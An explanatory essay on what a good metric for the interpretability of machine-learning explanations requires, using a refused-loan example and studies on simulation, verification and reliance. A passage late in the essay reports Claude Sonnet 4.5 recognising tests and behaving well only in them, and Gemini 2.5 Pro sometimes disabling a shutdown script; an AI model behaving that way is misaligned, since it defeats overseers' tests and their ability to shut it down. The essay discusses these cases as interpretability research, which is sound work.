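# What a good metric for the interpretability of explanations requires

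## What is being measured, and where the requirements come from

An interpretability metric is a number meant to measure how well people can understand a machine-learning model through an explanation. A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past examples to turn an input into an output. A bank's model, for instance, takes in the details of a loan application and returns the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. Many such models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspection, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have built explanation methods, which produce an account of why a model gave a particular output. Banks, hospitals and regulators need metrics to judge whether those accounts are useful.

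### A refused loan

Suppose the bank's model gives the average applicant a 20% probability of default and one particular applicant 46%. The bank refuses anyone above 30%, so it refuses her and explains that her three missed payments raised her probability by 18 percentage points, her debts raised it by 13, and her eleven years with one employer lowered it by 5. This kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input, or feature, a score for its influence on the output.

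SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) outputs a list of this kind, giving each feature a contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's figure and the average (18 + 13 − 5 = 26). LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for cases close to the applicant's. The simple model is typically a weighted sum of a few features, and LIME outputs the weights. For images, the usual form is a saliency map, a heat map over the picture whose bright regions counted most towards the output.

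Methods like these analyze a finished model and rely on approximations. Seth and Sankarapu point out in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) that the result may miss part of how the model decides, and that slight changes in the input can produce very different explanations. So the applicant's letter can fail in at least two ways. Its list may be wrong about the model, or it may be right and still not help her.

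### Fidelity, understanding and satisfaction

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. In the loan case, it concerns whether the missed payments moved the model's figure by 18 points, not whether people who miss payments default more often. A faithful explanation of a bad model will therefore reproduce the model's mistake. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* calls the first question fidelity and the second accuracy. The chapter also explains that fidelity is hard to check because real data contain no ground truth for explanations. In the loan case, there is no list of correct contributions to compare with SHAP's list.

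Understanding is what a person gains from an explanation. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) use a term from psychology, "mental model", for a user's understanding of how the AI system works. One way to test this understanding is a simulation task, such as showing a loan officer new applications and asking which ones the model will refuse. An officer who has learned something from the explanations should do better than one who has never seen any.

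Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. They measure it with a questionnaire on which users rate statements, for example that the explanation has sufficient detail or seems complete. They distinguish satisfaction from goodness, which independent researchers judge with a checklist before any user has worked with the explanation.

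These may not rise and fall together. In their conceptual model, Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations lead to better mental models, which lead to better performance and appropriate trust, but they warn against taking this for granted. They cite older work in which operators controlled a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect, and they note that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. The most direct evidence on explanations of models comes from Hase and Bansal, who in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) ran simulation tests on five explanation methods and also asked users to rate the explanations. The ratings did not predict which explanations helped people foresee the model's outputs. This result comes from one set of experiments on text and tabular data and may not hold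 everywhere, but it is enough to rule out using satisfaction as a stand-in for understanding without checking.

Fidelity and understanding are also distinct, though harder to separate. If the bank sends the applicant a list of all two hundred of the model's features with the contribution of each, the letter may be perfectly faithful and she may still learn nothing. If the bank tells her that her income was too low, when income hardly counted, she will find the letter clear but predict the model's behaviour wrongly. Both faults lower scores on a simulation task, so a poor score does not show whether the explanation was false or merely opaque. Finding out which requires a separate measurement of fidelity.

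*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the formulas that papers use and finds the same term standing for different quantities and different terms standing for the same one. Two papers that both report "fidelity" may therefore not have measured the same thing. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) proposes handling this variety with a sort of nutrition label that states the intended audience and reports interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness and faithfulness separately. The paper's own example shows why one figure is not enough. A doctor who learns that a method is 85% faithful knows that it will misdescribe the model 15% of the time, but not whether she will be able to understand its explanations the other 85%.

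### Measures and thresholds

Hoffman and colleagues also distinguish a measure from a metric. A measure is a scale together with a way of taking readings on it. A metric, in their sense, is a threshold on that scale used to make a decision. In their example, a surgeon who specialises in carpal tunnel syndrome and succeeds less than 90% of the time may well be in trouble, while a spinal surgeon with a 90% success rate would be considered a miracle worker. The scale is the same, but what counts as good on it depends on the application. "Metrics come from policy," they write, and more careful measurement will not supply the threshold.

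Suppose loan officers who see SHAP explanations correctly predict 80% of the model's decisions. A developer looking for faults in the model might be pleased with that result, but a regulator who wants every refused applicant to know what to change might not be, even if both read the data correctly.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the word differently. It defines a metric as a mathematical function that quantifies an evaluation criterion, so the metric is the number itself or the rule for getting it. This is the ordinary usage in machine learning and business, and it causes no problems as long as the pass mark has a separate name, such as "threshold". Hoffman and colleagues' point that somebody has to choose the threshold and answer for that choice still holds under this definition.

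### Who takes part in the evaluation

A metric also depends on which people the evaluators test and on what task. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which Molnar's chapter summarises. At the application level, the explanation's intended users try it on their real task. Molnar's example is software that marks fractures in X-rays, tested by radiologists. He suggests as a baseline how well a human would explain the same decision.

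At the human level, the task is simpler and laypeople take the place of experts. Evaluators might show them several explanations and ask them to choose the best. Laypeople are easier to find than experts and cheaper to hire, especially when the experts would be radiologists. At the function level, evaluators compute a proxy for interpretability without involving people. If earlier studies have shown that users can follow decision trees (models that reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions), the depth of the tree can serve as a score, with shallower trees scoring better.

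For the loan, an application-level evaluation would test the explanations on the bank's own officers or refused applicants in the course of real business. A human-level evaluation would recruit volunteers and give them made-up applications. A function-level evaluation might count the features in the letter, or delete the missed payments from the input and check whether the model's figure falls as much as the explanation implies it should. Deleting inputs can yield evidence about fidelity. Counting features yields evidence about understanding only if earlier research has found that people understand shorter lists better. Molnar's chapter accordingly describes the function level as working best where someone has already done the human-level work. Function-level evaluation saves effort, but without such studies it can't show whether people understand the explanations.

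### Four requirements from start-up analytics

The discussion so far leaves many possible metrics and no way to choose among them. One short set of requirements comes from outside the field, in *Lean Analytics*, a book by Alistair Croll and Ben Yoskovitz for people starting companies. Its chapter *How to Keep Score* describes founders as often "not entirely sure what business" they are in and needing to find a product and a market before the money runs out. The chapter presents its criteria for a good metric as rules of thumb. Yoskovitz lists all four in a post for the site OnStartups: a good metric is comparative, is understandable, is a ratio or a rate, and changes behaviour.

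Yoskovitz gives a reason for each requirement. Comparing a metric across periods, groups of users or competitors shows which way things are moving, so a 10% rise in conversion (for example, the share of visitors who become customers) since last week is more informative than a conversion rate of 2% on its own. A metric has to be understandable because people who cannot remember or discuss a number will not change how they work when it moves. He suggests testing this by showing the numbers to outsiders. Ratios and rates are comparative by nature and easier to act on. Yoskovitz considers the requirement that a metric change behaviour by far the most important of the four. He advises anyone who does not know what they would do if a number rose, fell or stayed the same to look for a better one, though they may keep recording the old one in case it becomes useful.

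Yoskovitz supports all this with examples about customers, not with data. Croll told Computer Weekly, for *Lean analytics to change business decision making*, that the approach was meant for business decisions generally, not just for start-ups. That claim is broader, but it still doesn't cover explanations of machine-learning models. Whether the requirements apply to them depends on whether each still makes sense when rephrased as a question about an explanation.

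A comparative metric needs a baseline. Suppose loan officers correctly predict 80% of a model's decisions when they have SHAP explanations. We can't tell whether the explanations helped until we know how well the officers predict without them. If the model refuses four applicants in five, an officer with no explanation can also score 80% by always answering "refuse". Current work on explanations already includes this comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of models, defines the utility of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the probability without it.

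"Understandable" has to be defined for a particular reader, because the explanation and the number that grades it have different readers. The applicant reads the explanation. The number goes to a manager or a regulator, who may know no statistics. If they cannot interpret it, that is a practical problem, and also an embarrassing one for a metric of interpretability.

Requiring the metric to be a ratio or a rate means choosing a denominator. One can count correct predictions per question, per second, or per applicant who opened the letter, and these can put explanation methods in a different order. Requiring it to be "behaviour-changing" means identifying what the bank would do differently because of the result. It might replace SHAP with LIME, rewrite its letters, or stop sending explanations that have turned out to do nothing. This requirement concerns the behaviour of whoever reads the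 metric, which is easily confused with the behaviour of whoever reads the explanation.

Searches of the web and of research preprints found no paper or post that applies the four requirements by name to explanations of models, so this use of them appears to be new. The requirements come from business analytics, and applying them here is an analogy with no track record. Other work has reached some of the same requirements by starting from explanations rather than customers. The nearest match is probably *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019), which argues that a fair comparison of explanation methods must hold the task and the model constant. It proposes measuring how much information people's answers carry per second, with and without explanations, and comparing methods by the increase. This metric meets the requirements of being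 comparative and being a rate.

### Four requirements from the proposed AI Act

Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), lawyers and computer scientists at the University of Bologna, also arrived at four requirements, but in a quite different way. In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, they examined what the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, would demand of explanations, and derived from that the properties a metric of explainability would need.

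Sovrano and colleagues found two purposes for explainability in the proposed EU AI Act. The first, which they call user-empowering explainability, comes from Articles 13 and 14. Users of a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the person who supervises the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output. The second purpose is compliance. Article 11 requires the provider to keep technical documentation that covers the general logic of the system, so that the provider, and later the authorities, can check the system against the law. Article 29 serves both purposes. It requires a user who foresees a risk to suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor, which the user can only do with some idea of what the system is about to do.

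The paper concludes that a metric should be at least risk-focused, model-agnostic, goal-aware, and intelligible and accessible. A risk-focused metric measures how well the explanations let someone assess the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people affected by the output. A model-agnostic metric suits every kind of AI system under the Act. A goal-aware metric can adapt to the different needs of providers, users and standards bodies, and applies across all the high-risk uses in the Act's list. Information about an intelligible and accessible metric is open and others can reproduce its results, because otherwise, the paper argues, the metric would be even less understood than what it is meant to explain.

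The survey grouped existing metrics by the theory of explanation behind each. Reproducibility counted heavily against those that rely on human participants, including the questionnaires and performance tests of Hoffman and colleagues. The survey rated these metrics model-agnostic and goal-aware but "unlikely" to be accessible, because they are expensive and hard to repeat. This verdict seems too broad. Ratings of how satisfying an explanation feels may well be hard to reproduce, but if a simulation task has a published protocol and right and wrong answers, another laboratory can run it again with new participants, at a price, and report how much the result varied. Only one family of metrics received no unfavourable verdict, and its single member in the survey was a computed score for text that two of the four authors had devised.

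### What neither list guarantees

The two lists overlap less than one might expect. By "intelligible and accessible", Sovrano and colleagues mean open and repeatable, whereas by "understandable" Yoskovitz means that people can remember the number. Sovrano and colleagues don't require a baseline, so a metric could meet all their requirements without showing whether the explanations are better than none. They also don't ask whether the number would change a decision, perhaps because in certification the decision is already defined: the system meets the standard or it doesn't. Yoskovitz's list omits reproducibility and the people affected by the system, so a bank could follow it and choose a metric that changes the bank's behaviour but has no bearing on the applicant's rights.

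Other lists fill some of the gaps. After running hundreds of thousands of A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a product), Microsoft names six properties of a good metric, including sensitivity and trustworthiness. Its example of an insensitive metric is its own stock price, which will not visibly move after a small product change. Seth and Sankarapu want metrics for explanations to be robust and resistant to tampering, because researchers can adjust an evaluation's settings until their preferred method wins.

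The most serious gap is validity, which is whether the metric measures the property it is named after. Start-ups can often leave this unstated because purchases are logged, and a conversion rate that counts purchases measures conversion. Understanding isn't logged in this way. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) describes a metric as at best a proxy for the characteristic of interest, and notes that people in AI tend to conflate the characteristic with the procedure for measuring it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* warns that once people do this, they can no longer ask whether the metric was appropriate.

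A metric can meet all four business requirements and still fail to measure interpretability. Suppose the bank records the share of refused applicants who agree that they understand the decision, and compares applicants who received SHAP explanations with those who received only the refusal. The result is comparative, a ratio, and easy to understand, and the bank will switch methods if it drops. But it measures satisfaction, and Hase and Bansal's ratings are a reason to be wary of relying on that. The Bologna list has a similar gap, because Sovrano and colleagues treat truthfulness as separate from explainability, on the ground that an explanation can be of high quality and wrong. A score for how many questions about risk a text answers, with new questions for each audience and the whole procedure open to inspection, could meet their requirements and give full marks to a text that answered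 every question falsely.

Hoffman and colleagues tested the validity of their satisfaction questionnaire. Eight volunteers used it to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control, some good and some deliberately bad, with irrelevant details and incorrect statements. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people. A bigger sample might settle whether the questionnaire measures satisfaction, but to show that refused applicants understand their refusals, the bank would have to ask them something they could get wrong, such as whether the model would have approved them with one missed payment instead of three.

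## Choosing the decision and the behaviour to record

### Two readers, two kinds of behaviour

If the bank asks refused applicants what the model would have done with one missed payment instead of three, it records something they can do with the letter. Yoskovitz's requirement is instead about the manager who reads the number. A metric is behaviour-changing if its value changes what the manager does next. It is behaviour-tracking if it records what applicants or officers do when they have an explanation, rather than what they say about it.

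A metric can be behaviour-changing without recording behaviour, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a bank tracks the share of refused applicants who say they understand the decision, and switches explanation methods when that share falls. The metric changes what the bank does, but it records only opinions. The bank's website might also log how long each applicant keeps the letter open. Reading time is behaviour, but if nobody at the bank knows whether a long time means interest or confusion, the bank won't change anything in response to it.

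Opinions are more dangerous to record here, because the bank will act on them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested how far satisfaction ratings can mislead. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which fictional Americans should claim Social Security to receive the most money. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also received an explanation of why that answer was best, another received a "placebic" explanation, which looks like an explanation but adds nothing new, and the third received none. All three groups then answered ten more cases without help. People who had read real explanations made smaller errors than those who had read placebic ones, yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. A manager relying on the ratings would have had no reason to prefer the explanations that led to smaller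 errors.

Shymanski and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves to match a benefits calculator, so their result concerns explanations in general more than SHAP or LIME, though it agrees with what Hase and Bansal found for explanations of models. Their study also shows that a result can depend on how the recorded behaviour is scored. The group with real reasons did not significantly beat the group with no explanations when answers were scored by years of error (p = 0.073). It did (p = 0.036) when the same answers were scored by the bonus that participants earned, which fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four.

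One metric can both record people's behaviour and guide a decision. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), researchers timed graduate students and postdocs as they answered questions about a model, then used the response times to choose which model to test next. The times were probably noisy, because only seven or nine people were timed on each model.

### From the decision to the task

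It is tempting to begin with a task that is easy to run and look for a use for the result later. To get a metric that is behaviour-changing, it is safer to work in the opposite order:

1. Name the decision, along with who will make it and what the options are. "Find out whether the explanations work" is not a decision. "Decide whether loan officers will see SHAP lists beside the model's figure from January" is one.
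2. Name the value that would reverse the decision. The bank might plan to introduce the lists and agree to cancel them unless officers who see them overturn at least five more of every hundred wrong refusals than officers who see only the figure.
3. Choose a task whose outcome bears on that value. Here the officers need a set of old applications that includes refusals the bank now knows to have been mistakes.

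People are most likely to skip the second step. It has to come before the data is collected, because afterwards almost any result can look good enough to somebody who already wanted the lists. Five in a hundred is a threshold of the kind Hoffman and colleagues describe, so somebody at the bank has to choose it by weighing the cost of the lists against the harm of wrongly refusing people. If no value would reverse the decision, the bank has already decided and doesn't need the study. Naming the value also helps to determine how many participants the study needs, since smaller differences take more people to detect.

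The third step rules out tasks that would otherwise look reasonable, such as simulation, in which officers predict the model's decisions. An officer might predict every refusal and still agree with all of them, including the wrong ones. A high simulation score would therefore give the bank no reason to expect the lists to help officers overturn mistakes.

### Behaviours to choose from

There is no standard task for evaluating explanations. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 studies that tested explanations on users and found that they evaluated 30 different components. Only 19 of the studies used an evaluation framework that another study in the sample also used. Many of the components are perceptions, such as trust or satisfaction. The behaviours fall into a few types.

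| Behaviour | What the bank would ask | A decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output (simulation) | Will the model refuse this applicant? | Whether officers can warn people before they apply |
| Predicting the output after a change | Would it still refuse her with one missed payment? | Whether the letters show applicants what to change |
| Verifying an output | Does this refusal follow from the reasons given? | Whether a complaints team can check decisions |
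| Finding the model's errors | Is 46% badly wrong for this applicant? | Whether human review is a real safeguard |
| Following or overriding advice | Having seen the figure, what do you decide? | Whether officers should have explanations at all |

Someone who can predict a model's output may still be unable to predict how that output would change with a different input. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested the two abilities separately. Participants worked out a model's output for one input, then its output after a change to that input. An officer can often predict a single decision correctly by knowing that the model refuses most people. To predict the effect of a change, she needs some idea of how much the missed payments count, and so does an applicant who wants to be accepted next year.

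Verification tests only whether a decision follows from the stated reasons. A refusal can pass this test and still be a bad decision, because the reasons may be bad. Finding errors requires knowledge of borrowers as well as of the model, so a low score on that task may reflect inexperienced officers rather than poor explanations.

Following advice is the hardest behaviour to interpret, because it is good only when the advice is right. The bank therefore learns little from counting how often officers follow the model unless it separates the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong, as reliance ratios do.

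### Complexity and three of the tasks

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared three of these tasks: simulation, verification and prediction after a change, which they call the counterfactual task. Their explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. For example, one rule might be that when it is rainy and an alien is grumpy, the alien wants dairy or vegetables. The rules were about aliens so that participants could not use what they already knew. Half of the experiments used rules that recommended meals, which was meant to feel low-risk, and the other half used rules that recommended medicines, which was meant to feel high-risk.

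Lage and colleagues made the rules more complex by adding lines or terms within a line, by adding "cognitive chunks" (newly defined concepts that the reader has to work through to reach the answer), or by repeating the same conditions in more of the rules. They ran a separate experiment for each of these three kinds of complexity in both settings, and recruited 150 people for each of the six experiments. Every participant did all three tasks, and the researchers recorded response time, accuracy and a rating of how easy the explanation was to use. Of the 900 recruits, 367 remained in the analysis. The rest were excluded mostly because they had failed practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the tasks reasonably well.

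New concepts slowed people down most, by about six seconds each. Each extra line added about a second, and repeated conditions had no statistically significant effect. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition each time than when they gave it a name and defined it once. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make a list harder to scan, but they did not test this.

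Participants took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual ("what-if") questions than on simulation questions, and made more errors on the counterfactual ones. The same kinds of complexity caused trouble in every task, in both settings, so a quick simulation task may rank formats in the same order as a slower task. That ranking can help someone decide what to cut from an explanation, but finding out whether applicants can answer counterfactual questions within a minute requires absolute times for those questions.

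None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. If the bank had measured only accuracy, it would have concluded that complexity does no harm.

The ratings in this study varied with response time, which seems to contradict Shymanski and colleagues. The results probably differ because participants here were asked how hard an explanation was to use, immediately after using it, and every explanation contained the answer. People may well be able to judge effort even if they are poor judges of whether they have learned anything. Lage and colleagues mention another possibility, that online workers like fast tasks because they earn more per hour.

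The experiments used no machine-learning model. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and the rules stayed on the screen and completely determined the answer. A SHAP list gives only the contributions for one applicant, so the officer has to guess how the model will treat the next one. The experiments are good evidence of how quickly people can use a complete explanation, but they provide little evidence of what people can infer from a partial one.

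### A model that was easier to predict and harder to correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that an explanation can help with one behaviour and hurt another. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

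The model predicted an apartment's price as a weighted sum of its features. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights (the "clear" model), and others saw only the predicted price (the "black box"). With the clear two-feature model, participants could work out the prediction on paper by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. On the apartments that the researchers compared across groups, both versions gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in what people did had to come from how the model looked.

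The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of five groups, four with a model and one without. After ten practice apartments, the people with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The experiment measured simulation error, which is the gap between a person's guess and the model's prediction, and deviation, which is the gap between the model's prediction and the person's estimate of the price. A small deviation means that the person followed the model closely.

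People with the clear two-feature model had the lowest simulation error, as the researchers had expected. But on ordinary apartments, how far they deviated from the model's price did not differ significantly from how far people with the eight-feature black box did. This mattered because everyone would have done better on average on those apartments by simply accepting the model's price. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 or more, so they could have missed a smaller difference but probably not a large one.

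The last two apartments had odd layouts, which the model handled badly. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. A good judge should deviate a lot from the model here. People who could see the weights deviated less than people who could not, so transparency made them worse at correcting the mistake. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model put it at $1.19 million. People with no model came closer to the true price than people who had one, although deviation did not differ significantly between the clear and black-box groups.

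A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all twelve apartments before seeing the model and revised them afterwards. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the model's. If a loan officer first puts an applicant's risk at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 46% and settles on 33%, she has moved 13 points out of a possible 26, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people with clear models were no worse at correcting the odd cases.

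Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two explanations. The weights might give people so much to look at that they overlook a strange layout. Alternatively, people who had just worked out the model's excessive price might stay anchored to it, so that doing well at simulation contributed to the failure at correction. The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the simulation step. People with the clear model still corrected less, so anchoring on their own simulation cannot fully explain the failure. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between clear and black-box models was no longer significant, which fits the overload explanation fairly well.

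A bank with these results could call one presentation "more interpretable" only for a particular purpose. If its officers need to anticipate the model's predictions, the bank should show them the simple formula. If they need to catch the model's mistakes, the formula alone may make them worse at this, and the bank should add a warning on unusual applications or ask officers for their own judgement first. Participants' reported confidence would not have settled the choice either. In the first experiment, they reported a quarter of a point more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but relied on it no more. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment.

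These experiments tested laypeople with nothing at stake, using one kind of model and one kind of decision. They compared visible weights with hidden ones and did not test SHAP or LIME. Loan officers who see unusual applications every week might notice them without a warning. The bank would have to test whether its own officers do, but it can no longer assume that a good simulation score means better decisions.

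### Actionability as a standard

So far the people acting on explanations have been users of a model. Developers act on explanations too, by changing the model itself. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that research on explaining models should answer for what it lets people do. They call a piece of work actionable if its insights inform actions towards goals outside interpretability research. By actions they mean human decisions in response to the insights "that would not have been taken otherwise". That last condition is very close to Yoskovitz's requirement, moved from the metric to the explanation. (An older literature uses "actionable" more narrowly, for explanations that show a refused applicant what to change.)

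Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is less concrete than instructions that somebody could carry out. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper that proposes a precise change to a training procedure but never tries it would be high on concreteness and low on validation.

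Orgad and colleagues propose different criteria depending on what the action affects. For changes to a model's outputs they ask for four things:

- The method should beat ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the instructions to the model or training it further. Comparing explanation methods only with one another is, in their phrase, "grading on a curve".
- The explanation should pick out parts of the model that really cause the behaviour, so that altering those parts has the predicted effect.
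- The finding should carry over to other models and settings.
- Altering the parts in question should leave unrelated behaviour alone.

For decisions about using a model, such as the bank's, they ask whether explanations improve people's performance on the task the model supports, make sense to their audience, and stay stable when the input changes slightly. For policy decisions, they ask whether a method gives regulators feasible new options, for instance by making audits cheaper than pausing a deployment.

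The criteria for use correspond roughly to tasks that the bank could run. An experiment can test whether loan officers make better decisions with SHAP lists. The policy criterion is much harder to turn into a number, and the paper does not supply one.

This position paper gives examples of research that led to practical changes, but no evidence that research improves when reviewers apply the criteria. It reports that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. That figure may not be typical of the field, because the workshop was specifically about actionability. It is still sound advice to state who is supposed to act on an explanation and what they would do, and then check whether they do it. To show that an action "would not have been taken otherwise", the evaluator must also find out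 what people do without the explanation.

### Can a task reward tools that explain nothing?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes a similar case from the experience of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the computations inside neural networks. The team gave up on complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and now judges its work by "proxy tasks", objective tests on present-day models that stand in for a larger goal, such as detecting deception in future ones. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

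The team's main example is its work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each feature will mean something to a person. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress largely by approximation error, which reflects how much is lost in this representation. The error fell, but nobody could say how low it had to go, which means, in terms of the procedure above, that no value of the error would have reversed a decision.

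Testing the sparse autoencoder features on tasks was more informative. The researchers had expected classifiers built on the features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The features also did poorly when used to remove knowledge from a model, though they were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Based on these results, the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and it doubts it could have reached that conclusion with any confidence without the tasks. This is one team's account of its own past, but it is a real case of one metric changing a decision where another had failed to.

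A tool can succeed at a task without anybody understanding anything. Google DeepMind's own leading example can be read that way. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what its developers intend), it found a rate of 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers then subtracted from the model's internal activity a pattern associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than anything from sparse autoencoders. By the post's account, the researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

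This was valuable as a repair to a broken safety test, but it is weak evidence that people understand the model. If such results decide which research continues, a method that reveals how a model works but loses to a simple trick will be abandoned. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* compares this to the history of AI, saying that deep learning researchers stopped trying to understand cognition so they could optimise more legible metrics.

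The bank could have the same problem. Suppose SHAP lists are longer for unusual applicants, on whom the model makes more mistakes. Officers might learn to distrust any refusal with a long list. They would then overturn more wrong refusals, and the bank's metric would improve, even though the officers had learned nothing about how the model weighs debts or missed payments. An update that made all the lists the same length would eliminate the gain.

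One reply is that some tasks require understanding. Google DeepMind cites a study in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it. A falsifiable prediction can also test understanding. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. If so, a clear instruction that shutdown took precedence should end the behaviour, and it did. The researchers did not have to look inside the network, so the case supports the view that understanding can be tested by results, but it does not show the value of looking inside.

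The team also recognises that people who optimise a proxy too hard end up gaming it, and recommends asking regularly how the task could drift away from the goal. Its post describes a lie detector that does well on a benchmark but catches only explicit admissions and misses strategic deception. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, goes further and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. In that project, the group needed to be sure it had suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, but tuning the method to reach a desired misalignment rate would have been a mistake, because the group was trying to find out what that rate was.

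Other researchers reject the standard itself, at least for basic science. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks, partly because this would make it much easier to work out what is going on in them. Bau (2025) responded to the pragmatic programme in *In Defense of Curiosity*. Orgad and colleagues summarise his position as being that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. They accept this and ask only that researchers keep track of what the field's insights make possible. Google DeepMind also concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but argues that too many researchers already prefer it.

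This disagreement is about how to fund and direct research, where the benefits may be decades away. The bank must decide in January, so it has good reason to judge the lists by what officers do with them. It can still guard against the long-list problem by adding a few what-if questions about applicants the officers have not seen. If officers overturn more wrong refusals but do no better on those questions, the bank might keep the lists for now, but it should test them again whenever the model changes.

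## Setting up a fair comparison between explanation methods

Officers who get 80% of the bank's what-if questions right with SHAP lists may still have learned nothing from the lists, because always giving the same answer can score just as high.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models in place of human readers to judge how large the errors were in forecasts of a household's electricity use. The language models chose from four options, ranging from "small" to "very large". Given the forecasts, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's general accuracy, they chose correctly 41.7% of the time. That is better than the 25% expected from guessing, but worse than the 48% they would have scored by always answering "medium", since 29 of the 60 forecasts had "medium" errors.

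### What has to stay the same

The bank needs a second value to set beside the 80%, and everything except the explanation should be the same for both.

- **The model.** Schmidt and Biessmann's rule of fixing the model and the task matters because some models are easier to predict than others, whatever the explanation.
- **The task.** In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, people made more errors on what-if questions than on simulation questions. A score of 80% on one cannot be set against 75% on the other.
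- **The inputs.** Both groups should get the same applications and see the same details of each.
- **The participants.** Lage and colleagues dropped recruits who failed practice questions, and scores from such a group will look high next to those of a study that kept everybody. Within one study, the usual remedy is to assign people to groups at random.
- **The time allowed.** Officers with a longer explanation may do better only because they spend longer on each case. The bank can set one time limit for everyone or record the time as well as the answers.

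A fair comparison should keep constant how much of each input people can see, which is easy to overlook. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares two forms of counterfactual explanation. Both describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, but the "point" form gives a single value and the "interval" form gives a range. Only the interval form significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and the effect vanished when the researchers hid key features of the input. If the bank tested one method on full applications and another on summaries, it could mistake the effect of the summaries for a difference between the methods.

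### Control conditions

A control condition is a version of the test that leaves out the thing being studied. Each of the usual controls rules out a different reason for a good score.

| What the comparison group sees | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|
| The application only | Officers could do this well without the model |
| The application and the model's figure | The figure helped, and the explanation added nothing |
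| The figure with an empty or random explanation | Any text or chart would have had the same effect |
| The figure with a rival method, such as LIME | Another method would have done better |

Suppose officers decide 60% of old applications correctly on their own, 70% with the model's figure, 73% with the figure and an empty explanation, and 74% with the figure and a SHAP list. If the bank had compared the SHAP group only with officers working alone, it would have credited the lists with all 14 points. Ten of those points came from the figure, three from having something to read, and one from the lists' content.

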